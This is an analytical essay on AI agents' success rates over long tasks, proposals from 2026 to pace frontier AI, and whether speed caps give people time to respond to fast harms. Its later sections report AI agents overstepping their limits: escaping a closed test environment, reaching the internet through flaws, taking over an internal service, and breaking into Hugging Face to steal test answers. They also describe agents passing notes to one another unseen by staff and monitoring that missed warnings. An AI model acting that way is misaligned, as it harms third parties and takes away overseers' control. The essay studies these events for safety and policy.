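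Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. A task consists of many steps, and a fatal mistake in any of them ruins the whole. If the chance of such a mistake is the same for every minute of work, counted in the minutes a person would need, success declines like the radioactivity of a decaying element. The chance of failing in the next minute, for an agent that has not failed yet, is called the hazard. With a constant hazard, the 50% time horizon h is the agent's half-life, and for a task of length L:

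**chance of success = 2^(−L ÷ h)**

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

An agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours has a 2^−10 chance, or about 0.1%, of completing a task that would take a person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. If it keeps working until it makes a fatal mistake, it completes on average 16 ÷ ln 2, or about 23 hours' worth of human work. After that, its useful work per FLOP is zero, so its total work stops growing however long it runs.

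Slowing the agent's chips does not change any of these figures, because Ord measures the half-life in human working time. A task that takes a person 160 hours still counts as 160 hours when the agent's computation takes ten times as long.

A slowdown lowers an agent's chance of success if some failures become more likely as time passes. For example, prices change, passwords expire, and people who promised to help leave the company. Ord's model does not cover such failures, but it is easy to extend. Suppose a 16-hour task takes the agent one day at full speed, and each day there is a 2% chance that something changes and ruins the plan. The agent succeeds 49% of the time at full speed, 41% at a slowdown factor of k = 10, and only 7% at k = 100. An agent that regularly checked its information could avoid some of these failures.

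### Whether the risk falls as the task goes on

Ord presented the constant-hazard model as a rough starting point and has since abandoned it. The model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a sixth and a quarter.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. This curve has an extra parameter, here called κ (kappa), which sets how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls if κ is lower and rises if it is higher. The chance of success becomes 2^(−(L ÷ h)^κ). Estimates of κ clustered around 0.6 for AI models, and the estimate for people was about 0.37.

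The table compares the two models for an agent with a 16-hour horizon. The last column uses the type of curve METR fits, with the 80% horizon set at a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 hours | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |
| 1,600 hours | practically zero | 0.002% | 1% |

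A 6% chance of completing a month's work is low, but it is about 65 times the chance under the original model. Ord thinks the Weibull curve is slightly more plausible than METR's, although METR's fits the data a little better. He stresses that there is not enough data to tell which curve is right for very long or very short tasks, so the figures for 1,600 hours are little more than guesses.

The falling hazard may also be an illusion. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) shows that curves like METR's cannot reveal what happens during a task, because they combine tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half the tasks in a test are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 80 hours. The agent would succeed at 25% of the 80-hour tasks and 12.5% of the 160-hour tasks, whereas a single constant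 hazard that gave 25% at 80 hours would give 6% at 160 hours. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half, so the average overstates the agent's chance of finishing a long, hard project.

Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these explanations. If every task has a constant hazard, two runs of a task should both succeed exactly as often as one run succeeds at a task twice as long. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign that any model's hazard falls during a task. For five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases, the results suggested a rising hazard, which would make the 0.1% figure too high for a typical hard project.

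The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker in the newer release, and it disappears if the analysis includes only tasks on which METR had timed people. The evidence may also show only that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. The paper is a preprint by one author, who checked the proofs but left much of the mathematics to AI assistants. For now, nobody knows whether an agent that has worked on a project for 100 hours without failing is less likely to fail in the next 100.

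### Splitting, checking and retrying

The main reply to Ord's model is that people rarely do a month's work in one unbroken attempt. They divide it up, check each part and redo whatever is wrong. The model's central assumption, that a mistake ruins the whole task, therefore fails.

Suppose the 160-hour task splits into ten 16-hour pieces, and a perfectly reliable test shows whether each piece is right. The agent succeeds at a piece half the time, so it needs two attempts per piece on average, or 20 for the whole project. The table compares this with repeating the entire task until it works. It assumes that a full attempt takes a day at full speed, that the agent learns whether it succeeded only at the end of an attempt, and that attempts are independent.

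| Method | Average number of attempts | Time at full speed | Time at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole task, constant hazard | 1,024 | 2.8 years | 28 years |
| Repeat the whole task, κ = 0.6 | about 16 | about 16 days | about 160 days |
| Ten checked pieces | 20 short ones | 2 days | 20 days |

*Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from the first method that cheaper computation barely extends what agents can profitably do, because the cost of each success rises exponentially with the length of the task, while the cost of human labour rises in proportion to it. The same arithmetic suggests that a rate cap would have little effect. With a 16-hour half-life, every 16 hours added to a task doubles the number of attempts needed for each success. A tenfold slowdown would therefore shorten the longest task an agent could finish in a given time by at most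 about 53 hours.

Another post on the forum, *On economics of A(S)I agents*, argues that splitting a long plan between several agents is worse than letting one agent retry. If an agent's failure rate falls during a task, each new agent starts again at the high initial rate. This is right if nobody checks the pieces, because ten agents in a row would all succeed only 0.1% of the time, compared with 6% for a single agent. But with a reliable test after each piece, splitting takes about an eighth as long as letting one agent retry.

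So the result depends heavily on how often the test passes failed attempts. If it passes one in 20, the chance that all ten finished pieces are sound drops from 100% to 61%. If it passes one in five, the chance drops to 16%.

Retrying also helps less when an agent keeps failing in the same way. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's repeated runs, in which 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, meaning that a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, about 60% of the sets would have been unanimous. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that a score of 70% can describe an agent that always succeeds at 70% of tasks, or one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time at any task. Retrying helps only the second agent, because the first would fail the same tasks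 again without a different method or some help.

The translation of Bun is good evidence that splitting can work. Three engineers would work roughly 6,000 hours in a year. Even with a half-life of 100 hours, Ord's original formula gives a single unbroken attempt of that length a 2^−60 chance of success, which is effectively zero. Sumner's agents finished the job because the compiler and an existing test suite kept exposing their mistakes, and because he changed their instructions when necessary.

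Many harmful projects would have no such tests. An agent trying to gain political influence in secret cannot test its plan the way it can test code, and it may learn of a mistake only when somebody notices it. Kwa and colleagues observed in 2025 that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to seek out information, even though newer models had become much better at adapting to their mistakes. A harmful project that consists mostly of software work, such as a search for security flaws, is easier to check.

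### Limits outside the computer

An agent that corrected all its mistakes would still have to get results in the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because testing, adoption and institutional change all take time. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

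One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the medical software company Epic. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was no help in spotting the illness early. Trying the tool on real patients exposed the error more surely than more computation would have.

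Some knowledge requires experiments that are slow or risky for the people involved. The AI AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars learned through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but took over two decades because each round on real roads had to be safe. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan adds that developing a medical treatment often requires trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. An agent whose plan needed such trials one after another could complete only two or three in 30 years, however fast it computed.

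Adopting a new technology can take even longer. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers to suit it.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss rate caps. Their argument is mainly about how quickly AI has effects, and it sets no ceiling on the total. Yampolskiy's patient AI could wait through decades of slow adoption. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, people limit the total by keeping control over how much power an AI gets, where power means its ability to change its environment. They recommend auditing and monitoring AI systems and giving them access only to what their work requires. These measures would restrain a slow agent as well as a fast one, provided people kept them up for as long as the agent ran.

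In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the two later clarified where their argument applies and acknowledged that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. A biological attack would still require materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which people can restrict. A cyberattack has fewer such requirements, and they expect poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

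Narayanan said in July that the framework holds "unless and until" past patterns break, for example through AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts it would remove bottlenecks such as clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, *At a glance*, includes "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research" from August 2026, which is based on early evidence from two case studies.

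### Evidence that would decide the question

METR's existing data are not enough to choose between Ord's model and the reply to it, because they never show the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests giving agents progressively longer opening parts of a project, up to the whole, with repeated runs at each length. Researchers could also deliberately insert errors. If agents usually failed to find the errors, and success on each project fell with length at least as fast as Ord's original formula predicts, the sceptics would have a strong case. If agents found and repaired most of the errors, long running times would be worth much more.

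A trial of splitting up projects should use ones without a ready-made test suite, such as planning a business or investigating a scientific question. One group of agents would attempt each project in a single run, and another would divide it up, check the pieces and retry. Independent experts would judge the quality of the finished work, since agents that check their own work may miss the same mistakes twice.

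Researchers could test the effect of a speed cap by running the same agents at full speed and at a tenth of it, both in a setting that never changes and in one that changes every day. Equal success rates in the unchanging setting would confirm that failures come from the work itself, not from how long it takes. Any extra failures by the slow agents in the changing setting would show how much outdated plans reduce their success.

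## The case for a speed limit as a way to gain time

The practical argument for slowing AI down is that even if a slowdown sets no final limit on what AI can do, it gives people time to make the eventual result safer. Experiments on how well agents stay on course would take months or years, as would most of the other work people might want to finish before AI becomes much more capable.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if they spent that time on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models were too weak to show the deception and hacking that researchers need to study. He changed his mind because AI now does much more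 of the work of building its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without being asked to.

### What people would do with the time

Most advocates want the time mainly for alignment research. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that human researchers are too few and too slow, so AI systems will have to do much of this work. Those systems will also need time, and a slowdown has to leave them enough computing power for the research. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it depends on biological brains.

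The extra time could also go toward improving security. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, US companies are far from able to keep out a hostile state's hackers. A rival could therefore steal a powerful model soon after a US company built it. The proposal also mentions using the time for safeguards against misuse and ways to deal with job losses.

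Amodei adds that the public needs time to deliberate about how society should use AI. The year or two he mentions is short for that, since the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to taking effect.

Some advocates mainly want time to arrange a longer slowdown. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that their plan to restrict research computing would gain about a year. They consider a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement.

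### The proposals of 2026

The most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, describes its terms. The US and China would track down about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both countries inspect. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would hold the ceiling near the level of the most gifted humans and use AIs at that level to work on alignment for about ten years.

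Plan A does not aim for a much longer delay because its planners expect the agreement to weaken over time. Arms control treaties often collapse. A country that had hidden the remaining 1.5% of chips might build a dangerous AI after a decade or more, and better chips and algorithms would eventually allow a university laboratory to build one. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale because it requires world leaders to set aside politics and self-interest.

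The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, also from July, asks for much less. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. More than 1,300 employees of US AI companies signed it, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* The passage Fist and Khan quote does not say when to use those tools or how much to slow development.

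Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He stresses that pacing does not mean halting model training. A November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds a legal "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal as requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland, who works on pacing at the AI Futures Project, estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

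Amodei's speed limit, like most of the 2026 proposals, slows the development of new models and leaves existing ones running at full speed. It does not restrict how many FLOP/s an agent may use. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reassures its audience that companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT exactly as they do now.

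Some proposals would slow AI development but make the cumulative work of existing agents grow faster. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that cuts the share of its compute spent on improving AI from 64% to 19%, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. If the company's total compute stayed the same, its current models could do about 2.7 times as much work for customers.

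### Four ways to slow development

The August proposal from the AI Futures Project is the most detailed on rules for a single country. Its writers spent less than a week on it and call it tentative. They suggest that the US government start with the simplest of four options and move towards better but harder ones, choosing either the second or the third along the way.

During a temporary pause, companies would have to stop improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by requiring them to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training. Companies could still prepare training data before the pause, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

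Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, which would keep their revenue coming in, and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable. To keep customer work from being used to develop AI, companies would agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

A regulator would find it hard to tell safety research from research that improves capabilities, so companies would have to publish the results of the safety work and most of its code. A company that used its safety allocation to make AI more capable would do all the work itself but share the benefit with its competitors. But full publication could discourage companies from testing their best models, because the experiments would reveal trade secrets. The proposal therefore allows some exceptions and suggests starting with a safety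 share of about 5%.

Under a minimum age for AI assistants, companies could use a model in their research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. This would slow research a great deal when AI is improving quickly, because the permitted models would be much worse than the newest ones. When progress is slow, the older models would be nearly as good, so companies would lose little. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI was capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals.

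Under a limit on assessed risk, independent assessors would estimate each company's existential risk, meaning the chance that its work leads to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. The government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. A company could continue at full speed if it made its systems safe enough, for example by choosing a safer design that needed ten times more computation.

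The proposal illustrates the 1% figure with a scenario in which three companies race at full speed and the chance of an AI takeover is 75%. The risk limit reduces that chance to about 40%, which would still be an extraordinary risk to accept. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure for each hour an aircraft flies.

A monthly limit on risk has the same weakness as a limit on FLOP/s, because the total keeps growing. If three companies each ran an independent risk of 1% every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach 30% after one year and just over 50% after two. Only a monthly limit that kept falling could hold the total down over a long period.

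The group's members have since disagreed with parts of this plan. The August proposal called the risk limit its best guess at the ideal rule, but warned that it would take longer to prepare and could be hard to carry out well. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to approve. He would begin with simpler rules, such as a six-month minimum age for models used in AI research.

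### When extra time is worth most

The August proposal still gives a good reason to want something better than a constant limit on compute. If a company may use only a fixed percentage of its compute to improve AI, most of the extra time comes while AI is relatively weak.

Suppose AI development passes through four stages, each half as long as the one before because better AI speeds up the research. A rule then halves the speed of research in every stage. Suppose also that better AI doubles the amount of safety research people can do per month with each new stage. One unit of safety research is the amount people do in one month of the first stage.

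| Stage | Length at full speed | Length at half speed | Time gained | Safety work per month | Extra safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 1 unit | 12 units |
| 2 | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 2 units | 12 units |
| 3 | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 4 units | 12 units |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 8 units | 12 units |

The rule gains 22.5 months in total, but more than half of that falls in the first stage and only six weeks in the fourth and last. The extra time produces 48 units of safety work, but it would produce 180 if it all came in the last stage.

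The AI Futures Project gives two reasons to prefer gaining extra time late in development. Going too fast is more dangerous then, and the more capable AIs can help with alignment and governance. The second reason depends on whether people can trust those AIs, since the extra months would be worth much less if an AI sabotaged its safety research. More capable models are also more dangerous if someone steals them.

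Anyone who waits until the most valuable moment to slow down may also miss it. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may work less well than expected. He adds that other countries have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now is convincing because the company has to give something up.

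The August proposal tries to get the benefits of both. It would test moderate restrictions immediately, then tighten them sharply once AI was so good at programming that companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up the AI. The group's median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo similarly favour combining a cap on research compute, which takes effect immediately, with a minimum age for AI assistants, which helps more later.

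### What a delay costs

Even a perfectly managed slowdown would postpone the benefits of safe AI, such as new medical treatments. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, he estimates that another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

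He thinks the first few years would easily meet that standard because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first, but that decades might not. He also cites a 2026 analysis by Bostrom that considers only people alive today. It favours a delay of at most a few years, beginning once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. This fits well with the argument for gaining time late, since more capable AI would speed up the easiest discoveries.

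The same calculation counts against an open-ended delay. Someone who believes the total risk from AI is only 1% cannot expect delay to reduce it by a percentage point every year. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would slow AI down even at that level of risk, or who would keep a restriction until somebody formally proved AI safe.

A long delay would also be hard to maintain. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He notes that progress would probably slow during a pause, and that a large group of countries could tighten its limits as algorithms improved. He expects such a group could prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years.

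### Whether the US can afford to wait

The most serious objection to slowing down is that China would keep going. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* cites David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, who put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". If the US slowed down for longer than its lead, an authoritarian government might be the first to build the most powerful AI. Amodei partly shares this concern, and it is one of his reasons for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

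The main reply is that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of US models and copy methods that US companies have shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the US so closely. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) adds that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

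These estimates support a slowdown of about a year, although ChinaTalk concedes that restricting US companies' compute would use up part of the lead. They do not show that the US could safely slow down alone for the "many years" that Lifland thinks are needed to make the risk very small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) rejects slowing down as a solution. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

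A delay of several years would therefore need China's cooperation, which Carlsmith argues is more achievable than it looks. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country alone rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if your rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you have a reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so you may well prefer to hold back as well. Each side could then choose restraint out of self-interest, provided it believed in the danger and could tell that the other was holding back.

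Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and DeepMind soon supported Amodei's September essay, and that OpenAI agreed to let in independent evaluators. But Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

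## Which harms can outrun a human response

Extra time helps only if people act before the damage is complete, and a few well-documented events show how long people take to act. Timings from financial markets are precise because exchanges record every trade. In the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, AI agents moved faster than the people responsible for them.

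### Markets that failed in minutes

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The crash began when a large fund used software to sell about $4 billion worth of E-Minis, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The software sold in proportion to the volume of trading, whatever the price. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the software sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to recover, even though the fund's software kept selling until 2:51.

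CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery by letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but slides from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) also show the rebound starting at the pause. The pause did not protect every market. Buyers had also disappeared for many individual shares, some of which sold for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

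Regulators took far longer to explain the crash than the exchange took to interrupt it. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) released preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In the full findings, they compare the sale with an earlier one of similar size by the same fund, which took more than five hours because people placed some of the orders by hand and the software took prices into account. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The slower sale probably gave buyers time to arrive, which supports the argument for slowing things down. But the market was also under unusual stress on 6 May because of the debt crisis in Greece.

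The trading firm Knight Capital had no such pause on 1 August 2012, when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. That is about 1,500 orders a second and a loss of roughly $10 million a minute. Staff first made the problem worse by removing new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. They had also missed the warning in 97 automatic emails about an error that Knight's systems sent them before the market opened.

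If the orders had gone out ten times more slowly and staff had still taken 45 minutes to stop them, the loss would have been about $46 million, assuming it grew in proportion to the number of orders. But a cap on AI computing would not have slowed the orders, because sending 1,500 simple orders takes far less computation than a language model needs to write one sentence. Some of the fastest harms come from programs that compute very little. Another example is the Morris worm, a small program that spread across the early internet in 1988 by copying itself. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) compares the worm to the agent's attack because both were experiments that escaped the lab.

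### Circuit breakers and speed limits

The five-second pause was a circuit breaker, an automatic halt that takes effect only when prices move too far too quickly. Under current rules, a longer one stops all trading on US stock exchanges for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A rate cap, by contrast, applies all the time and slows harmless activity as much as harmful activity.

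A halt adds a fixed amount of time to a harmful sequence of events, while a cap multiplies the time spent computing. Before the five-second pause on 6 May, the E-Mini had been falling steeply for about four and a half minutes. Slowing all trading by 2% would have stretched that fall by just over five seconds, but nobody would have noticed. The pause helped because the delay came all at once, so selling stopped while buyers looked at the new price.

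A five-second pause is long enough for other computers to respond but hardly long enough for a person to understand what is happening. Drum (2010) remarked that none of this was happening "at human speeds anymore". He was also uneasy that nobody had manipulated the market; the fund was only trying to protect its investments. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

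Somebody also has to choose a circuit breaker's trigger in advance. In markets, the obvious trigger is the price, which computers can check thousands of times a second. There is no similar number to check when an AI agent is quietly gaining access to a company's systems. A circuit breaker for agents would have to react to events such as an attempt to reach the internet from a closed test environment, and stop the agent automatically instead of leaving the decision to a busy employee.

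### Break-ins measured in minutes

Security companies track breakout time, which is how long intruders take to get from the first computer they enter to another on the same network. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. It also reports a case in which intruders started copying data within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and uses these figures to argue that defenders have to become faster.

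If computing speed determined the entire breakout time, a tenfold slowdown would lengthen the average from 29 minutes to nearly five hours, and a hundredfold slowdown would lengthen it to two days. The fastest case would take 4.5 minutes with a tenfold slowdown and 45 minutes with a hundredfold one. These times are upper limits because many intruders are people using ordinary software, and a cap on AI would slow them only where they depend on AI. Breakout is also an early step, so these figures do not show how long an intruder needs to do serious damage.

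### Thirteen hours at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and was running the tests in an environment that was supposed to be closed. Without being asked to, the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's August incident report, a prototype meant only for internal research did most of this, with some involvement from the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

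An agent ran its first command on one of Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, the agents had administrative control in several clusters, which are groups of computers managed together. Hugging Face cut the agents' network access on Monday 13 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives 14:14 UTC as the time of the last recorded action, 46 hours after the first command and at least 33 hours after the agents gained that control.

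The weekend may explain some of the delay. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a serious alert now reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. But the company's tools had been producing warnings during the attack, and according to noze, nobody put them together. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that the company's defences blocked many of the agents' attempts over several days without anyone reacting.

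The number of attempts made the warnings harder to interpret. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including 7,677 on the 11th alone, or about one every 11 seconds. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most failed. The forum user skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's engineers as saying that the failures hid the successful attempts. The engineers thought a capable human attacker could have found the same weaknesses. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly finds that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new.

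The damage was limited. The agents took test answers from five datasets and downloaded four private collections of source code, but Hugging Face found no changes to the models and data it offers the public. Adrien Carreira, one of its engineers, told Forlini that the agents tried destructive commands on the company's cloud systems only in a trial mode that changes nothing. Hugging Face was lucky in what the agents were looking for, because an attacker who wanted to destroy data would have had more than a day to do it.

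### The same attack, ten times slower

If computation had set the pace throughout, a tenfold slowdown would have stretched the 13 hours to 130. Hugging Face's 46 hours would then have been enough to cut the agents off about a third of the way through. By then they would have done only what they actually did in the first four and a half hours, which included stealing passwords and keys to several internal systems. The break-in would still have been serious, but the company probably would not have lost several clusters.

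Assuming that computation set the pace overstates how much the cap would have slowed the agents, because they also had to wait for other companies' servers to respond. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Share of the 13 hours spent computing | Time needed at k = 10 | Cut off after 46 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 130 hours | Yes |
| 50% | 71.5 hours | Yes |
| 20% | 36.4 hours | No, the agents finish first |

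People are better off at k = 10 if the agents spent at least about 28% of the time computing. That seems likely for agents built on large language models, which must generate text before each action.

A bigger uncertainty is whether Hugging Face would still have noticed as early. Suppose, for illustration, that the decisive alarm went off only after a certain number of suspicious actions, and that staff reacted within six hours of it. The alarm would have come after 40 hours at full speed and after 400 hours at k = 10, and the agents would have controlled several clusters long before that. A slower attack might also have been easier to spot, since staff would have had only about 770 actions to review on the busiest day. The slowdown therefore helps if people check at regular intervals, but hardly helps if they wait for warnings to accumulate.

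A cap could slow the defenders too. Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and a cap that slowed it tenfold would have removed most of that time saving.

Aguirre's cap would probably not have affected the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were involved from 7 to 13 July. If they all ran at once, each writing 100 tokens a second at one trillion FLOP per token, they would together have used 1.2 x 10^17 FLOP/s, about a thousandth of the cap. Aguirre's much higher figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token gives 6.7 x 10^19 FLOP/s, which is still below the cap. These estimates leave out the text that the agents read, which could raise the total considerably.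 On the lower figure, though, slowing the agents tenfold would require a cap about 8,000 times stricter.

Even a cap that strict might not have delayed the attack. The agents exchanged messages, so their computation would probably count together under Aguirre's definition. OpenAI could then have complied by running 120 agents at full speed instead of 1,200 at a tenth of that speed. According to OpenAI, a single agent carried out the main sequence of the break-in. If that agent had been one of the 120, the 13 hours might hardly have changed, although it would have had fewer discoveries by other agents to draw on.

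### The 68 days before the alarm

OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions for weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The table gives the main dates from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first note |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | 0 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a security flaw, and around this time a team at OpenAI sees signs of the notes and of forbidden internet access | 14 |
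| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' notes, but they let the test continue | 46 |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents had taken over an internal service, and switch it off | 54 |
| 7 July | The tests resume | 56 |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet | 57 |
| 11 July | An agent runs the first command at Hugging Face | 60 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off access | 62 |
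| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it | 65 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents attacked Hugging Face | 69 |

The agents active during these 68 days belonged to different training and test runs and were not carrying out one long attack. The one that left the first note was only looking for a file. But later agents found such notes and added their own, and the prototype that led the attack was trained while the notes and the route to the internet were available.

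People had enough time to intervene. Staff decided on 27 June to let the test continue, two weeks before the first command at Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also quotes.

Speed is even harder to blame for what happened in early July. OpenAI took the compromised service offline, replaced it, repaired the flaws it had found and stopped the security tests until 7 July. That slowed the tests more than any speed cap would have. Yet agents found other flaws and were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to such incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered.

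A rate cap would have given people more days to work this out. There were 46 days between the first signs in late May and the first command at Hugging Face, and at k = 10 there could have been as many as 460. If there were a 5% chance each week that someone grasped the problem, the chance that someone did so in time would rise from 29% to 97%. But this calculation assumes people keep looking when nothing new happens. On 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, new activity by the agents got people's attention, and a slowdown would have delayed that activity too.

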